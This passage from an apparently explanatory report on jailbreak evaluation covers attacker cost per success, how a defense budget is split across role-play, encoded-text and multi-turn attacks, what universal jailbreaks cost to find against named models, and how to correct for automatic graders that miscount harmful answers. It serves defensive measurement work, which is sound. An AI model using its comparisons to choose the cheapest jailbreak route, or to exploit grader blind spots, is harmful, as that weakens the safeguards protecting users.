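Their cheap random test was still good at locating weaknesses. In the two models that failed, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations worked best in nearly the same fields of harm as the expert's combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could use random combinations to find where effort is short, then pay experts to measure the shortfall. This worked for fields of harm but may not work as well for attack patterns.

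### The attacker's cost as a measure

Success rates don't measure how much work an attack takes. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent per request by the success rate to get the budget spent per success, and measures a defense by how many times it multiplies that amount.

In the running example, suppose an attempt takes 1 minute with role-play, 2 minutes with encoded text and 10 minutes with multi-turn escalation. Without a defense, a role-play success takes the attacker 1.7 minutes on average (1/0.6). Under the minimax plan, it takes 5.5 minutes, 3.3 times as long. All three patterns succeed equally often under the plan, but a success takes an average of 11 minutes with encoded text and 55 with multi-turn escalation, so an attacker who wants to save time would use role-play.

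A developer who wants to maximize the time an attacker needs per success, even with the fastest pattern, would put 2.29 units into role-play and 0.71 into encoded text. Both patterns then take the attacker 8.2 minutes per success, but encoded text succeeds 24.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% under the minimax plan. The time-based plan is better than the minimax plan against spammers, who need many successes and have limited time, but worse against someone who wants one dangerous answer and is willing to spend an extra ten minutes on it.

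*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a milder correction, in which a success counts for less the more steps it took. With the paper's settings, a success that uses every allowed step still counts as 0.8, so quick and very slow attacks get similar scores. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) keeps more of the information by reporting risk as a function of the computing power an attacker uses. This allows comparisons between attacks that use the same computing power, which addresses a question that Nasr and colleagues left open.

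Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where they found none, they give a lower bound, because the true cost could be much higher or there might be no universal jailbreak to find.

These prices depend heavily on who is searching. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's 500, a rate about 12 times as high. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's rate was about 26 times as high. Only the first person to find a jailbreak pays the price, so a high price protects best against attacks that people can't easily share.

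### Graders that miscount

All these measures depend on judging which answers were harmful, and when there are thousands of answers, another model usually does the judging. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automatic graders with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless text around an answer, without removing anything harmful, could reverse more than half of these models' correct detections. Gao didn't tune the general-purpose models' instructions, so they might have caught more with better instructions.

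Automatic graders can overcount or undercount harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders often performed little better than chance on answers to attacks, and that this inflated many published success rates. The problem is worst for attacks that generate many answers and keep any the grader flags. If a grader wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack with 100 tries has a 90% chance of an apparent success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. But in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator found harm in 494 of 618 answers, most of them hard cases, while the automatic graders found it in 402.

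A developer who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader misses a share *m* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

The grading system that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed ones as successful. With those error rates, a reported success rate of 18.2% means a true rate of about 21%. A pattern that succeeds 1% of the time would appear to succeed 3% of the time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time would appear to succeed 32% of the time. These errors make well-defended patterns look worse and poorly defended ones look better, which can hide a misallocation.

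If the errors differ between patterns, each pattern needs its own correction. The same system missed 33% of harmful answers about biology but only 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. If both fields showed a success rate of 18% and the false-flag rate was 2.3% in each, the true rates would be about 24% for biology and 18% for cyberattacks. A developer who trusted the raw numbers would think the two fields were equally well defended and put too little effort into biology.

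To estimate how many harmful answers the grader misses, people should label a random sample of answers for each attack pattern, including some that the grader didn't flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has human labels only for flagged answers, so its labels can be used to count false alarms but not missed harmful answers.
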